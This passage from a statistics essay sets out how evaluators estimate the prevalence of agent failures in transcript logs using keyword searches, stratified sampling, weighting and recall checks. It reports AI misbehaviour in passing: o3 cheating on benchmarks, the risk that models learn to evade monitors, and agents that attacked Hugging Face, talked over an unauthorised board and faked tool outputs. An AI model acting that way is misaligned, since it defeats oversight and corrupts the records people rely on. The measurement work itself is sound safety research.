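The formula assumes that the models produced equal numbers of transcripts. A bigger log or a more careful reading of the matches wouldn't remove the last term, because the missing failures aren't among the matches. Recall could realistically differ between models, since Dubois and colleagues saw the wording of refusals vary especially between model generations.

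A single character in a search pattern can distort a comparison. Kashif and colleagues asked three models what to do in situations such as a request for housing assistance, and varied whether the person was American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused any prompts. It refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. But 20 of its refusals about North Koreans spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the researchers' original pattern contained only a straight one. That pattern found 71 of the 91 refusals, which lowered the ratio to 1.15. It hid most of the difference because its recall was 100% for prompts about Americans and 66% for prompts about North Koreans.

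A word that shouldn't be on the list can also create a difference. Kashif and colleagues also scored the responses with HurtLex, a published list of hateful words, and the average score was 1.5 times as high for prompts about North Koreans. The software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex includes "can", so every refusal counted as containing a hateful word. Removing "can" from the list lowered the ratio to 0.97.

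A difference between two rates can be real even if the two sets were searched unevenly. METR reported that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST. It suggested several reasons, including that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But METR also searched the two sets differently. On RE-Bench, it looked for very high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating that way. On HCAST, people read only what the monitor flagged. If the monitor missed half the HCAST cases, the true ratio would still be above 20. The search could explain the whole difference only if the monitor missed about 98% of the cheating on HCAST, which seems unlikely because it found four of the five known cases in METR's small comparison.

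The same distortions affect trends over time. If a new version of a model stops apologising, the number of matches may fall even if the number of failures doesn't. If the evaluator adds terms that raise recall from 50% to 80%, the confirmed count rises by 60% without any change in the model. Running the new list on the old transcripts corrects for the added terms, but not for the change in the model's wording. The raw rate in an enriched sample also depends on the mix of transcripts read. An evaluator who reads 200 matches and 800 other transcripts one month and 500 of each the next will see the rate rise from 6.2% to 15% in an unchanged log.

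A drop in the count is especially suspect after a developer has tried to fix the failure. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating might teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. The attempted fix would then lower recall, and the count would fall as a result. METR says that if obvious cheating disappeared, it would need to check more carefully that the problem was gone.

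### Testing a search on the cases that supplied its terms

An evaluator wants to know the search's recall before comparing anything. They can't measure it on the failures that supplied the search terms, because they chose the terms to match those failures.

The 60 failures among the matches in the invented example can't be used on their own to estimate the keyword search's recall, because every one of them contains a keyword. Adding the two failures from the remainder gives a recall of 60 out of 62, or 97%. This estimate is wrong too, because the evaluator read a much smaller share of the remainder than of the matches, and so found a much smaller share of its failures.

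Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating an LLM judge on transcripts that nobody used to refine its instructions. A keyword list should likewise be tested on failures that didn't supply its terms. Setting aside some of the confirmed failures isn't enough if an earlier version of the search found them, because they are likely to share vocabulary with the cases that supplied the terms. The evaluator needs failures found without the keywords, but the original random sample of 300 contained only one, and it has already supplied terms.

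Wiegand and colleagues showed that a test can be badly misleading when the held-out cases were selected the same way as the training cases. They trained a classifier on tweets from a set of 16,165 that other researchers had collected with 17 search terms. Its F1 score on held-out tweets was 0.80, which looked surprisingly good because fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained a word from a standard list of abusive terms.

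This happened because of how the researchers had collected the tweets. Many were about women working as football commentators, and these were very often sexist. The words most strongly associated with abuse therefore included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, which was closer to a random sample, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse were nearly all insults and swear words. Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most about 5% were.

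Some search terms were also associated with a particular label, such as "WomenAgainstFeminism" with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. Removing the 17 search terms from the text lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.76, and removing 25 topic words lowered it to 0.75. The score fell most, to between 0.53 and 0.62, when the researchers tested the classifier on the other five datasets.

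A single account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore also do well by recognising how these people wrote or what they wrote about.

Agent logs can easily have similar patterns. If most of the confirmed deletions come from one task about sales reports, "sales" will look like a good keyword, even when tested on held-out runs of that task. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random texts that contain the suspicious words and limiting the number of texts per author. For a log, the evaluator could read random transcripts that mention sales and limit how many confirmed failures come from any one task or user. This makes misleading keywords easier to spot, but it doesn't reveal failures that contain none of the search terms.

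### When enrichment does no harm

An enriched sample works well for questions that don't involve a rate, such as whether a failure happens at all. METR used one to check whether o3's private reasoning revealed its cheating. It gave OpenAI a classifier to run on 2,752 past queries, and OpenAI returned the 15 instances with the highest scores and 10 random ones from the rest. METR read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it was about cheating. The ratio of 15 out of 25 can't be used to estimate how often o3 reasoned about cheating, because those 15 were chosen for their high scores.

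Enrichment also helps the evaluator define the failure, because unclear cases are rare and a random sample may contain none. On one programming task, METR found that agents often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. It was unclear whether this counted as cheating, since there were no answers to read. METR counted it because the model might have learned the behaviour by cheating in training. The 140 harmless matches in the invented example contain the same words as the failures, so the evaluator has to say exactly what makes a transcript a failure.

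Finally, evaluators need many failures to test a scanner, and they find them very slowly by reading logs at random. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broad scanner, such as one that flags any internet use, and then reviewing the results by hand to find agents that looked up the answers. METR built MALT partly to test monitors. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the benign ones. These figures don't depend on how common bad runs are in the collection, but they do depend on which kinds it contains. METR cautions that its natural examples are few and not very diverse, and that its prompted ones are often obvious, so a monitor that does well on MALT may still miss subtler behaviour in real use.

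## Sampling and weighting so that the rate can be recovered

An evaluator can read a much larger share of the matches than of the other transcripts and still estimate prevalence, as long as the transcripts are chosen at random with known probabilities. In the invented log, weighting each sampled transcript by the number of transcripts it represents corrects the raw rate of 6.2%.

### The design

Survey statisticians call the method stratified sampling. They divide a population into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. A keyword search creates two strata, the matches and the remainder, and the work goes in this order:

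1. Run the frozen keyword list on the whole log, and count the matches and the remainder. These counts are exact, so they add no uncertainty.
2. Decide how many transcripts to read from each stratum.
3. Draw that many at random from each, and save the random seed so that someone else can reproduce the draw.
4. Shuffle the two samples together and label them without telling the readers which stratum a transcript came from.
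5. Weight the labels.

Readers have to label every transcript in the draw, including the long and dull ones. If they skip very long transcripts, the estimate covers only the shorter ones. The fourth step matters because a reader who knows that a transcript matched "I should have asked" may look harder for a failure in it.

### Solving the invented example

Let W be a stratum's share of the log and p̂ the share of failures in its sample, with M for matches and R for the remainder. The stratified estimate of prevalence is:

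p̂ = W_M · p̂_M + W_R · p̂_R = 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.25% = 0.845%

In a log of 100,000 transcripts, that is about 845 failures, with 600 among the matches and 245 in the remainder.

The same calculation works one transcript at a time. Each transcript's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, π, which is the chance it had of entering the sample. A match has a weight of 2,000/200, or 10, and a transcript from the remainder has a weight of 98,000/800, or 122.5. With y equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the sum over the sample divided by the size of the log, N:

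p̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/πᵢ = (60 × 10 + 2 × 122.5) / 100,000 = 0.845%

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It is unbiased because each failure adds 1 to the count on average. A failure with a 1 in 10 chance of entering the sample adds 10 if it enters and nothing if it doesn't, and a failure with a 1 in 122.5 chance adds 122.5 or nothing.

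Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that a stratified estimate is unbiased for any division into strata and any allocation of labels among them, as long as every stratum gets at least one label. A bad keyword list therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. But weighting can't make up for an unsampled stratum, so an evaluator who reads only matches has no information about the 245 failures in the remainder.

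Weighting can substantially raise or lower an estimate. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used an LLM to label whether users' tasks were completed in WildChat-4.8M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and had two people check a set in which the LLM's labels were very unevenly represented. The first person agreed with the LLM on 52% of the set and the second on 39%. After weighting, the estimated agreement across the whole collection was 72% for the first person and 81% for the second, which reversed their order.

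The evaluator in the invented example can compare the new estimate with the original random sample of 300, which contained one failure. If prevalence is 0.845%, a sample of that size has about a 28% chance of containing one failure or none, so the two results are compatible. Pooling the two samples would be a mistake, however, because the evaluator wrote the keyword list to match that one failure. The unmatched transcripts among the 300 are therefore guaranteed to contain no known failures, and adding them to the 800 would artificially lower the remainder's estimated rate.

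### The standard error

The variance of a stratified estimate is the sum of one term per stratum:

Var(p̂) ≈ Σ W² · (1 − f) · s²/n

Here n is the number of transcripts read in the stratum, f is the fraction of the stratum read, and s² is the variance of the labels, which is very close to p̂(1 − p̂) for yes-or-no labels. The factor 1 − f is the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the whole stratum has been read because nothing is left to estimate.

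| | Matches | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| W² | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 1 − f | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| s²/n | 0.21/200 | 0.0025/800 |
| Contribution to the variance | 0.00000038 | 0.00000297 |

The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the remainder, where the evaluator found only two failures. Each of them adds 0.12 percentage points to the estimate, while a failure among the matches adds 0.01. A third failure in the remainder sample would have raised the estimate to 0.97%.

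A simple random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a standard error of about 0.29 points and contained about 8 failures instead of 62. To get the standard error down to 0.18 points, the evaluator would have had to read about 2,400 randomly sampled transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, the keyword search saves roughly 240 hours of reading.

### An interval with two failures in the remainder

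The textbook normal interval is 0.49% to 1.20%. Its upper limit is too low because the method assumes the uncertainty is symmetrical. Two failures in 800 could easily come from a stratum with a true failure rate three times as high. For the remainder alone, the normal interval is −0.10% to 0.60%, while the Wilson interval is 0.07% to 0.91%.

*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends judging the margin of error relative to the rate. It found that a normal interval's coverage stays within two percentage points of 95% only if the margin is at most about 0.37 times the rate, but in the remainder sample the margin is 1.4 times the rate. The Wilson interval needed the smallest samples of the four methods the paper compared. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull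 intervals all had good coverage.

These are intervals for a single proportion, so the evaluator still has to combine the strata. One way is to measure the distance from each stratum's estimate to each end of its Wilson interval, then multiply by the stratum's share of the log. This gives 0.12 percentage points down and 0.13 up for the matches, and 0.18 down and 0.64 up for the remainder. Squaring the two downward distances, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.21, and the same calculation gives 0.66 for the upward distances. The combined interval runs from about 0.63% to 1.5%, or 630 to 1,500 failures.

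A Bayesian method gives a similar answer. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) covers searches for relevant documents in lawsuits, where most of the collection is also unretrieved and contains few relevant documents. Webber found that normal intervals for recall often had poor coverage. He recommended starting from a weak prior and estimating a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each part of the collection. In the invented example, adding random draws from the two distributions gives a 95% range of roughly 600 to 1,400 failures.

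*CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing AI benchmarks, reports two intervals for every stratified sample. One uses the variance formula above. The other is a conservative bound that holds at any sample size, although *CleanScore* warns that it can be too wide to be useful. Adapted to yes-or-no labels, the bound is too wide here, with a half-width of 4.7 points, more than five times the estimate.

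If the 800 transcripts sampled from the remainder had contained no failures, the estimate would have been 0.6%. The normal interval, 0.48% to 0.72%, would have been too narrow because the remainder would have added nothing to the variance. By the rule of three, the remainder's failure rate could still have been as high as 3/800, or 0.375%, which is about 370 failures.

### How to divide the reading

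The best split of 1,000 readings between the two strata is the one that minimizes the total variance. Ignoring the finite-population correction, a stratum with n readings contributes W²S²/n to the variance, where S is the standard deviation of its labels. One more reading lowers that contribution by about W²S²/n². If this reduction is larger in one stratum, moving a reading there from the other lowers the total variance. At the best split, the reductions are equal, so n is proportional to W × S, or equivalently to the stratum's size times S. This is Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

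For the matches, S is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.458, and multiplying by 2,000 gives 917. For the remainder, S is 0.050, and multiplying by 98,000 gives 4,894. The matches should therefore get 917/5,811 of the reading, or about 158 transcripts, and the remainder should get the other 842.

| Matches read | Remainder transcripts read | Expected failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 8 | 0.26 |
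| 158 | 842 | 50 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 800 | 62 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 500 | 151 | 0.22 |
| 800 | 200 | 241 | 0.35 |

The evaluator's split was almost as good as the best one, and it found 12 more failures. The split in the last row has a higher standard error than the 0.29 of a simple random sample of the same size. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) gives other cases where a stratified estimate has a higher variance than a simple one. An evaluator who wants to find more failures will be tempted to read too many matches.

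Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that nobody knows before the reading starts. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, therefore consider it generally infeasible for monitoring and give each stratum a share of the labels proportional to its size. The first row of the table shows proportional allocation for the invented log, where it loses most of the benefit of the search.

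A rough guess of the remainder's failure rate can work, because the allocation depends on the square root of a low rate. If the remainder's rate were 0.05% instead of 0.25%, the best number of matches to read would be about 295, and if it were 1%, about 86. The guess shouldn't be zero, even if a pilot sample finds no failures in the remainder, because the formula would then assign the remainder no reading.

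Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated LLMs' accuracy on benchmarks. They guessed the standard deviations from how consistently a weaker model answered the same questions, and added a constant so that no stratum got too few labels. On average, their method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes learning the standard deviations and adjusting the allocation during labelling.

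Once the readings are split reasonably between the strata, the best way to improve the estimate is to find a group within the remainder with a higher failure rate. Suppose unusual metadata picks out 8,000 of the 98,000 transcripts, and these contain 200 of the 245 failures. With three strata and the best split, 1,000 readings would give a standard error of 0.13 points instead of 0.18. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used ten strata, based on a classifier's scores, to check how well the classifier labelled text. In its simulations, drawing 60 texts from each stratum and weighting them reduced the variance of the recall estimate by a factor of almost three compared with random sampling.

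### Sampling by score

If a scanner gives every transcript a risk score, the evaluator can also use the scores to set each transcript's chance of selection. Pinterest has sampled content this way daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and the system divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that chance. A small constant added to every score keeps each item's chance above zero. In three policy areas, using the scores made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high.

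Favoring high-scoring items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues sampled in proportion to different powers of the risk score. Using the score itself narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a violation with a very low score was then rarely sampled but had a very large weight when it was. Liu and colleagues saw the same instability when they weighted individual questions, so they switched to strata.

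In the simulation, as the score went out of date and became worse at separating violations from other content, the interval widened by 27% and then 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the estimate. Similarly, after a model changes its wording, an old keyword list should find fewer failures and the interval should widen, but the estimate remains unbiased if the evaluator keeps sampling both strata.

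### An enriched sample of translations

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) shows the whole procedure on real data. Three LLMs each translated 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked these by a risk score based on how unusual the source passage was and how far the translation differed from the source and from the other two translations.

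The sample contained the 500 riskiest translations, plus 500 random ones from each of five lower-risk bands of about 9,000 translations. A translation in the top group therefore has a weight of 1, and the others have weights of about 18. Three LLM judges, who did not see the risk scores, labelled each translation by majority vote.

The judges found major errors in 207 of the 3,000 translations, or 6.9%. After weighting, the estimate for all 46,479 was 2.9%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 3.5%. The top group contained 140 of the 207 translations with major errors but accounted for only about 10% of the weighted total. Weighting lowered the rate of minor errors less, from 11.2% to 9.3%, because minor errors were spread more evenly across the bands.

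The correction from 6.9% to 2.9% follows from the sampling design, and anyone can check it from the published counts. The 2.9% is less certain than its interval suggests, because the study is a single-author preprint and its prevalence estimates rely on LLM labels. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked 500 of the labels himself and found that the LLM judges reported too many errors. He advises against reading the estimates as final expert error rates.

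### Setting the rules before reading

The evaluator's choices, including the keyword list, the sample sizes and the definition of a failure, could affect the result. An evaluator who can see the labels while making these choices may unintentionally steer the result towards the answer they prefer.

Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) plan to study correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*. They expect these to make up about 10% of responses, so 2,400 labelled responses should contain about 240. If a pilot suggests there will be fewer than 200, they will add responses with correct answers but low reasoning scores until they have confirmed at least 200 cases, and use weights to recover results for the whole population. They commit to fixing the enrichment rule and the weights before anyone opens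 the labels for the main study. They have not reported any results.

If an evaluator reads until a target number of failures turns up, dividing that number by the number of transcripts read overstates the rate on average, because the last transcript read is always a failure. When failures are rare, a target of r failures makes the estimate too high by an average factor of about r/(r − 1), which is 2 for a target of two but only 1.005 for a target of 200. The unbiased estimate is (r − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of transcripts read. Suppose the evaluator had decided to read the remainder until the second failure, and it was the 800th transcript read. The estimated rate in the remainder would be 1/799, or 0.125%, instead of 2/800. The estimate for the whole log would then be 0.72% instead of 0.845%, even though the transcripts and labels are the same.

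An evaluator who stops sampling once the interval looks narrow enough tends to underestimate the rate, because the estimated standard error is smaller when fewer failures happen to turn up in the sample of logs the search didn't match. Webber describes a similar temptation for people who evaluate their own searches. They may prefer a smaller sample of the unretrieved documents because it is less likely to include something the search missed.

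The simplest solution is to fix both sample sizes in advance. The evaluator can still read more matches afterwards to find examples, as long as they stay out of the estimate. A company that needs to check results as they arrive can use statistical methods designed for repeated looks, but the best split of labels between the two samples may then change. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can assign too few labels to the prompts that most limit how quickly evidence builds up.

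### Overlapping searches and repeated runs

Evaluators often run several searches, and the same transcript can match more than one. Suppose an evaluator reads 10% of one list's matches and, in a separate draw, 20% of another's. The probability that both draws miss a transcript on both lists is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so its inclusion probability is 28% and its weight is about 3.6. Giving it a weight of 10 or 5, as if it were on only one list, would inflate the estimate.

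Preventing the overlap is usually easier. Webber suggests using the intersections of several searches as strata. Two searches give four groups of transcripts: those that match both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each transcript belongs to exactly one group, so the formulas above apply without changes. The group that matches both searches will often have the highest failure rate.

Weights for several features need similar care. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-on instructions and scripts for agents. It deliberately oversampled skills with scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of the population, and took equal numbers from two sources of unequal size. The weights are 0.29 for skills with scripts, and 1.29 or 0.71 depending on the source. Multiplying these weights is safe only if the features are unrelated. If scripts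 are much more common in one source than the other, the evaluator should instead count how many items in the population have each combination of features.

When the evaluator draws transcripts individually, repeated runs of one task cause problems only for claims that go beyond the log. If 40 of the 60 failures among the matches came from a single task, the weighted rate would be a much less reliable guide to how often the agent would fail on new tasks. Metzger's sample also contains repeats, since its 3,000 translations come from only 2,587 passages. His interval of 2.3% to 3.5% matches the formula for individual draws, so it applies to the 46,479 translations but is probably too narrow for other Pali texts.

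For claims about new tasks, the evaluator can resample whole tasks at random many times and see how much the weighted rate varies across resamples. Shukla and colleagues plan to do this with mathematics problems. The method works poorly when there are very few failures. If the remainder contains two failures from different tasks, about one resample in seven would include neither.

Some evaluators read only a few runs of each task to avoid repetition. This changes the inclusion probabilities, so the weights have to change too. If a task has 50 matches and the evaluator reads 5 of them at random, each of those 5 has a weight of 10, while the only match from another task has a weight of 1.

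### When someone picked the matches by hand

Suppose the evaluator had chosen the 200 matches by hand, starting with those that looked most suspicious. The 30% failure rate would then describe only those 200, and no formula could extend it to the other 1,800, because nobody would know what chance each match had of being chosen.

The random sample from the remainder would still give an estimate of 245 failures there. The matches would contain at least the 60 confirmed failures and at most 1,860, since 140 were harmless. Before allowing for sampling error, prevalence would therefore be between 0.3% and 2.1%. The original random sample of 300 remains valid for the whole log, but its interval is almost as wide.

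A better fix is to treat the 200 hand-picked matches as a separate, fully read stratum. Each gets a weight of 1, like the 500 riskiest translations in Metzger's study. The evaluator then draws a new random sample from the 1,800 unread matches. If the sample contains 100 transcripts, each gets a weight of 18. This adds about 17 hours of reading and makes the estimated total unbiased again. The same approach works for any fully read group, such as all the runs that hit a token limit, provided the evaluator removes that group from the other strata before sampling.

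The evaluator could also read the other 1,800 matches, which would take 300 hours. The matches would then add no sampling error, but the remainder would keep the standard error for the log at 0.17 points. If the evaluator kept the random sample of 200 matches and used the 300 hours to read more of the remainder instead, the standard error would fall to 0.11 points.

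## Checking how many failures the keywords missed

By the weighted estimate, the invented log has about 600 failures among the matches and 245 in the remainder, so the search's recall is 600/845, or 71%. The evaluator needs this figure to decide whether to reuse the keyword list and whether confirmed counts from two models are comparable.

The most direct way to measure recall is to read random transcripts from the whole log until enough failures are found, then calculate what share of them contain a keyword. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points would take about 80 failures, which means reading over 9,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 0.845%. Evaluators therefore use checks that involve less reading but require stronger assumptions.

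| Check | What the evaluator does | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sample the remainder | Reads random transcripts that the search did not match | Readers recognise a failure when they see one |
| Trace an outside list | Looks up failures known from another record and counts how many the search matched | Listed failures are as easy to match as unlisted ones |
| Compare two detectors | Counts how many failures both of them found | The detectors don't tend to miss the same failures |

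### Sampling the remainder

The evaluator in the invented example has already done the first check by reading 800 transcripts from the remainder and finding two failures. The Wilson interval for the remainder runs from 67 to 889 missed failures, which puts recall between 40% and 90%. The more conservative Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 30 missed failures, which raises the upper end of recall to 95%. Uncertainty about the matches affects recall much less. If the remainder held exactly 245 failures, recall would vary only from 66% to 75% over the interval for the matches.

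Lawyers use the same check on document searches. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and often finds them with search terms. Sidley, a law firm, describes a case in which the parties agreed to an "elusion test" of one side's search. The searching side reads a random sample of the null set, which is the documents that matched no search term plus the matches that reviewers rejected as irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of documents in the null set that are relevant.

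In that case, Deal Genius v. O2COOL, the null set held 590,706 documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, according to the ruling published by FindLaw. That elusion rate of 0.08% implies that the search missed about 490 relevant documents, with a Wilson interval of roughly 135 to 1,800. Recall also depends on how many relevant documents the search found, so the elusion rate alone can't determine it. Missing 490 would mean a recall of 95% if the search had found 10,000 relevant documents, but about 50% if it had found 500.

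The usual sample sizes can also mislead. Sidley quotes a typical range of 1,000 to 2,400 documents, based on 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. That margin is two percentage points of the null set, which in the invented log would be 1,960 transcripts, more than twice the estimated number of failures in the whole log. The actual margin is smaller when the elusion rate is low, but it can still be very large compared with the number of failures.

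It makes more sense to start from the recall the evaluator wants to demonstrate. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from an association of e-discovery specialists (TAR is technology-assisted review), sets out the steps:

1. Work out how many misses the target recall allows. For a recall of at least 50%, a search that found 600 failures can have missed at most another 600.
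2. Divide by the size of the remainder. Here, 600/98,000 is 0.61%.
3. Find the smallest sample whose interval would stay below that rate.

After 800 transcripts, the upper end of the interval for the remainder is 0.91%, so the evaluator can't yet claim even 50% recall. To claim that, the evaluator would need to read about 1,800 transcripts from the remainder in total, if the observed rate stayed at 0.25%. ACEDS's example has a limit of 1.33%. A sample of 1,078 documents meets it if at most seven are relevant. In the invented log, the same limit would allow about 1,300 missed failures, which would mean a recall of only 32%.

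A very small sample of the remainder gives almost no information about how many failures the search missed. For example, METR's check of o3's private reasoning included only 10 random instances from the 2,737 that its classifier ranked lower. Even if none of the 10 involved cheating, up to 26% of the rest, or about 700, could have.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already accepted or rejected. One reason is that recall depends on how many relevant documents were found and how many were missed, and reviewers who accept irrelevant documents inflate the number found. The evaluator in the invented example samples both the matches and the remainder, but still relies on readers to label both correctly.

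### Why searchers overestimate recall

People who run a search see only what it found, so they can easily overestimate how well it worked. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how large this error can be. They tested STAIRS, an IBM search program, on just under 40,000 documents that a company had collected to defend itself in a large lawsuit. Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into searches.

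The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for as many revisions as they liked, and each search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that it had met this standard. Blair and Maron then measured recall for 40 of the requests. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

Precision averaged 79%, so most of what the lawyers read was relevant. This may have made the searches look successful, although Blair and Maron found no statistically significant link between high precision and a lawyer's satisfaction with the first results. To check whether the paralegals were the problem, they also had lawyers redo five of the searches. The lawyers' recall averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals on the same requests, but five searches were too few to show a real difference.

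The recall figures are probably too high. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so random samples from the whole unretrieved collection would have had to be very large. Blair and Maron instead sampled from subsets they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Blair and Maron didn't count relevant documents outside the subsets, so they call their recall figures maximum values. An evaluator can avoid this bias by treating the promising subsets and the rest of the unretrieved documents as separate strata and sampling from both.

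*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains why such tests are rare. Blair estimated that the study would have cost over $500,000 at 1996 prices. IBM had claimed that STAIRS achieved recall of 80% to 90% in internal studies, and both IBM and the company that owned the system had reasons to want a good result. Blair also quotes a reply from Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on document search, who considered the measured performance typical of systems in use and even rather good.

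The study is good evidence that an evaluator who feels finished after several rounds of revising a search may have found only a small share of the failures. The 20% average may not hold for LLM logs, because the lawyers were looking for documents on a subject, which people can write about in many ways, while some agent failures always produce the same error message.

### Tracing an outside list

Some failures leave a record outside the log, such as a refund or a restored backup. The evaluator can trace each record to its transcript and check whether the keyword search matched it. Suppose the company in the invented example has restored 20 database tables after agents deleted them, and the search matched 14 of their transcripts. Recall is then 70%, with a Wilson interval of 48% to 85%. This interval is narrower than the one from reading 800 transcripts in the remainder because all 20 cases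 are failures.

The estimate is valid only if restored tables are a fair sample of all deletions, and they probably aren't. Someone has to notice that a table is missing before it can be restored, and a user who notices may write "restore", one of the keywords, in the conversation. Deletions that nobody noticed are less likely to be on the list and less likely to match a keyword, so the true recall could be well below 70%.

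A much larger example comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test and communicated through an unauthorised message board. The investigators had two separate records, the agents' transcripts and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent in the test had written each message, so the investigators could use the board to check whether transcripts were missing.

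The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, including mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and of the vulnerabilities the agents used. To check coverage, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and judged that 15 were about the attack. In their transcripts, they could find the agent who wrote the message for only 3 of the 15. OpenAI found 6 with a more detailed search.

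OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the selected transcripts. The tracing missed some authors, so the true share was probably slightly higher. METR reports OpenAI's overall figure as roughly 30%. So a search for several plausible signs of the attack had missed most of the relevant activity.

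OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from 7 to 13 July that matched the pattern `github-remote-cache/zz`. The first part is the name of the storage area that held the board, and agents began their messages with "zz". Of these transcripts, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

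The investigators drew another 100 random messages and told an AI agent to search the transcripts exhaustively for each author. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For 6 more, it identified a likely author but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the last message at all. (These are the counts in the report's text. The rows of its table add up to 101.)

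METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity during those dates. The Wilson interval for 99 messages out of 100 is 94.6% to 99.8%, so the sample supports around 95% or more, though "well over" is slightly too strong given the lower end. METR estimates that the transcripts record a smaller share, a bit over 90%, because many have gaps or end early.

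OpenAI's first search could miss agents that took part in the attack without producing the signs on its list. The second search looked for the main board's location, which would almost certainly appear in the transcript of any agent that used the board. When a failure requires a certain command, address or file, that is often a better search term than words that merely sound suspicious.

The 99% is a share of messages, and the share of agents could be lower. An agent that wrote 500 messages was 500 times as likely to provide a given sampled message as an agent that wrote one, so the sample could easily miss gaps among agents that wrote few messages. The sample also excludes agents that communicated only elsewhere, because they would be missing from both the board and the pattern search. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package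 server that hosted it. METR says that this fits its understanding but that it didn't investigate the figure carefully.

The wider set included nearly all the messages' authors and readers, so the investigators could use the surrounding transcripts to work out what messages meant, sort them by project and reconstruct the order of events. They redid all their graphs and most of their analysis. They also found that agents had faked some tool outputs in their own transcripts, which an earlier LLM scan for deception had missed. A scan written specifically for tampering, with follow-up analysis, then found at least 96 cases.

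Another scan looked for communication outside the main board and missed one of the channels. The investigators found that channel through a scan for attempts to delete or edit messages. A scan can include a transcript and still miss a failure in it if the scanner was given the wrong question, so good coverage of transcripts doesn't guarantee good recall for every type of failure.

### Comparing two detectors

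An evaluator without an outside list of failures can use one detector to estimate how many failures another missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch carry marks. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

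Let N be the unknown number of failures. The first detector finds n₁, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same. If the detectors are independent, the first should find the same share of the second's failures as of all failures:

m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, so N ≈ n₁ · n₂/m

METR's comparison of its LLM monitor with its search for unusually high scores provides a small example. The monitor found four cases of cheating and the score search found three, with two found by both:

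N ≈ 4 × 3/2 = 6

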